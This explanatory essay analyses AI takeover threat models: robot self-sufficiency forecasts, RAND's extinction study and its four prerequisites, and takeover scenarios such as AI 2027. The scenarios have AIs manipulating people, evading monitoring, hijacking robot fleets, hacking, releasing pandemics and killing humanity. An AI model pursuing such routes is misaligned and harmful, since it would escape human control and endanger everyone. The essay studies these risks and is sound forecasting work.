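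Cotra wants to see graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoids manufacturers make. Google DeepMind demonstrated an advance in general-purpose robot control in 2025, and Cotra expects this kind of control to improve meaningfully within a couple of years. If it stagnated, she would move her forecast for the robot route to a later date. Most of all, she would like a map of the whole production stack, with a count of how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, which researchers could track from year to year.

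Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their number would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. The six-month doubling that Denain and Rivière found started from a very small base, so it is only weak evidence against his view.

Cotra and Lee would interpret some evidence in opposite ways. Suppose that in 2030 fixed robot arms and driverless trucks do 98% of the work in mines and chip factories, but there are hardly any humanoid robots. Cotra would see automation spreading through the stack roughly on schedule, while Lee would conclude that people were still essential. Lee's reading seems better on the narrow question of self-sufficiency. The remaining dependence on people would show up in Cotra's count of the people still needed, but not in a graph of the share of work automated.

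Robots that people buy for ordinary purposes also count. RAND, an American research organisation known for its national security work, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. An AI that took control of such a fleet wouldn't have to build its first million robots, but it would have to maintain them.

### RAND's study of human extinction

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could kill every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tested this hypothesis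 against three familiar threats.

| Threat | Could AI use it to kill everyone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | There are too few warheads to hit everyone or to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs |
| Pathogens | Plausibly, but with great difficulty | The AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves |
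| Climate manipulation | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with much stronger greenhouse gases | People could move towards the poles as carbon dioxide warmed the planet; to use the stronger gases, an AI would have to evade monitoring and organise production on an industrial scale |

RAND set a strict standard for human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster that ended industrial civilisation but left a few thousand survivors would therefore not count as extinction. The Sociable summarised the study as finding that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself but could still cause considerable devastation.

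Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI could not cause human extinction without four things: the intent to do so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need the last because the first attack would leave survivors, and the AI would have to keep attacking them after society began to collapse, while its own electricity and suppliers were failing.

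This strengthens the dependence argument in one respect. An AI that doesn't care about its own survival has no reason of its own to wait for automation. But if RAND is right, it would still have to outlast industrial society to kill everyone, because a single attack followed by a permanent blackout would probably leave some people alive.

However, the AI would only have to keep running until the last survivors were dead, which is much easier than being self-sufficient. If that took ten years, salvaged chips and power from a few working dams might provide enough computing. The AI would also need robots or human helpers to continue the attack, but it wouldn't necessarily need to make a new chip. The climate route is more demanding, because someone has to run the chemical factories.

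The study doesn't establish how likely extinction is. It examines only whether AI could cause it, not whether AI would try, and three familiar threats can't represent everything a superintelligence might invent. The study also has little bearing on disempowerment, since an AI could control the survivors without killing them.

### The order of events in takeover stories

The best-known detailed story of an AI takeover is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It includes numerical forecasts of AI progress and has two alternative endings, one of them fatal for humanity.

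Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes coding agents greatly speeding up AI research in 2027, with AI passing the human level in the middle of that year and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. Meanwhile, China steals the leading American model and an arms race begins. In the fatal ending, people have in effect lost control by about the end of 2027 without knowing it. Over the next two years they help the AI build a robot industry, partly to keep up with the rival country. The AI wipes out humanity by mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels and data centres, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

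The deaths therefore come about two and a half years after the loss of control, and the robots arrive between the two. Cotra cites the story as an example of an AI that becomes self-sufficient partly by manipulating people into building what it needs. Events follow a similar order in Turchin's hidden route, but not in Byrnes's early attack.

| Story | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, fatal ending | Humans lose control | People help the AI build a robot industry | The AI kills them |
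| Turchin's hidden route | The AI rules one country through figureheads | Robots build more robots | The AI attacks everyone else |
| Byrnes's early attack | The AI hacks computers and recruits helpers | Pandemics kill people | Robots rebuild industry from salvage |

In slower scenarios, robots can arrive before superintelligence. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, household robots reach about the same reliability and adoption between 2028 and 2030 that Waymo's driverless taxis had in 2025. Between 2030 and 2032, robots do several basic physical jobs, and unemployment is still only 7% to 8%. A superintelligence that appeared in that world would start with many more machines already at work than the one in *AI 2027*, so it might be able to do without people sooner after taking control.

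These stories are useful because writing them year by year makes it harder to overlook practical questions, such as who runs the power stations. A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not how likely it is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving one detail about the AI's goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and explained that any specific choice would be unlikely. A story with five steps, each 70% likely if the earlier ones happen, has only a 17% chance of coming true as written. The outcome could still be much more likely, because other sequences might also lead to it.

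### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. It first treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding, though Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says his own timelines were already somewhat longer. At the end of 2025 the group moved automated coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, and gave no date for a takeover, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. A few months later, after faster progress than it had expected, the group reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

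The largest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the group's response in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group's forecasters now expect an AI that can take over AI research in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz gives the first outcome a little under a 50% chance.

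Lifland added that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that such statements are confusing because some people use them to mean extinction and others to mean something closer to gradual disempowerment. Neither of the new forecasts is about an AI that can keep its own power stations running.

In lectures presented in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, warns of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and that people can no longer stop them. He thinks many people might die as a result, but his definition doesn't require it. He would put the chance of takeover at about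 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He stresses that nobody has a model or a set of similar past events from which to calculate such a number.

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's AI can't cause humanity to lose control. This is compatible with Christiano's warning, which is mostly about systems that developers haven't built yet.

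Christiano's and Cotra's forecasts are compatible too. If AI took control in 2029 and became self-sufficient in 2036, it would depend on human workers for seven years, or for nearly half a century using Lee's median estimate.

### Why a date for AGI isn't enough

Most forecasts about advanced AI concern thinking rather than physical work. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss why the idea of rapid industrial growth gets only about 1% of the attention that people give to rapid growth in AI's intelligence. Many definitions of artificial general intelligence leave out physical work altogether. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, defines AGI by knowledge work and has a separate forecast for how quickly it spreads through the economy. (There are exceptions. Cotra notes that Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum,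 has proposed a definition of AGI close to her idea of self-sufficiency.)

Small changes in how a milestone is defined can also change its forecast date a lot. Cotra once defined full automation of AI research as the point when a leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She writes that, for people who expect such milestones within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time remaining. Going from office work to every job in the production stack is a much larger change in definition.

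Converting an AGI date into a date for self-sufficiency requires an estimate of how long the technology takes to deploy. Cotra and Lee disagree about that delay, so two people who agree completely about AGI could still be more than a decade apart on self-sufficiency. Suppose that by 2030 AI can do all the necessary thinking and control robots well. Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt new abilities within a couple of years, so self-sufficiency might come soon after 2032 if there were enough robots. Lee would add at least 10 to 20 years, even if someone also built a good robot body in 2030.

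Forecasts of job automation have a different problem. GDPval, an OpenAI test made of realistic tasks from many occupations, seemed a good early indicator of automation, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that AI's economic effects stayed muted even though GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the test. Even an accurate measure of how many jobs AI had taken over would average across the whole economy, so it wouldn't show whether the narrower range of work that AI needs could continue without people.
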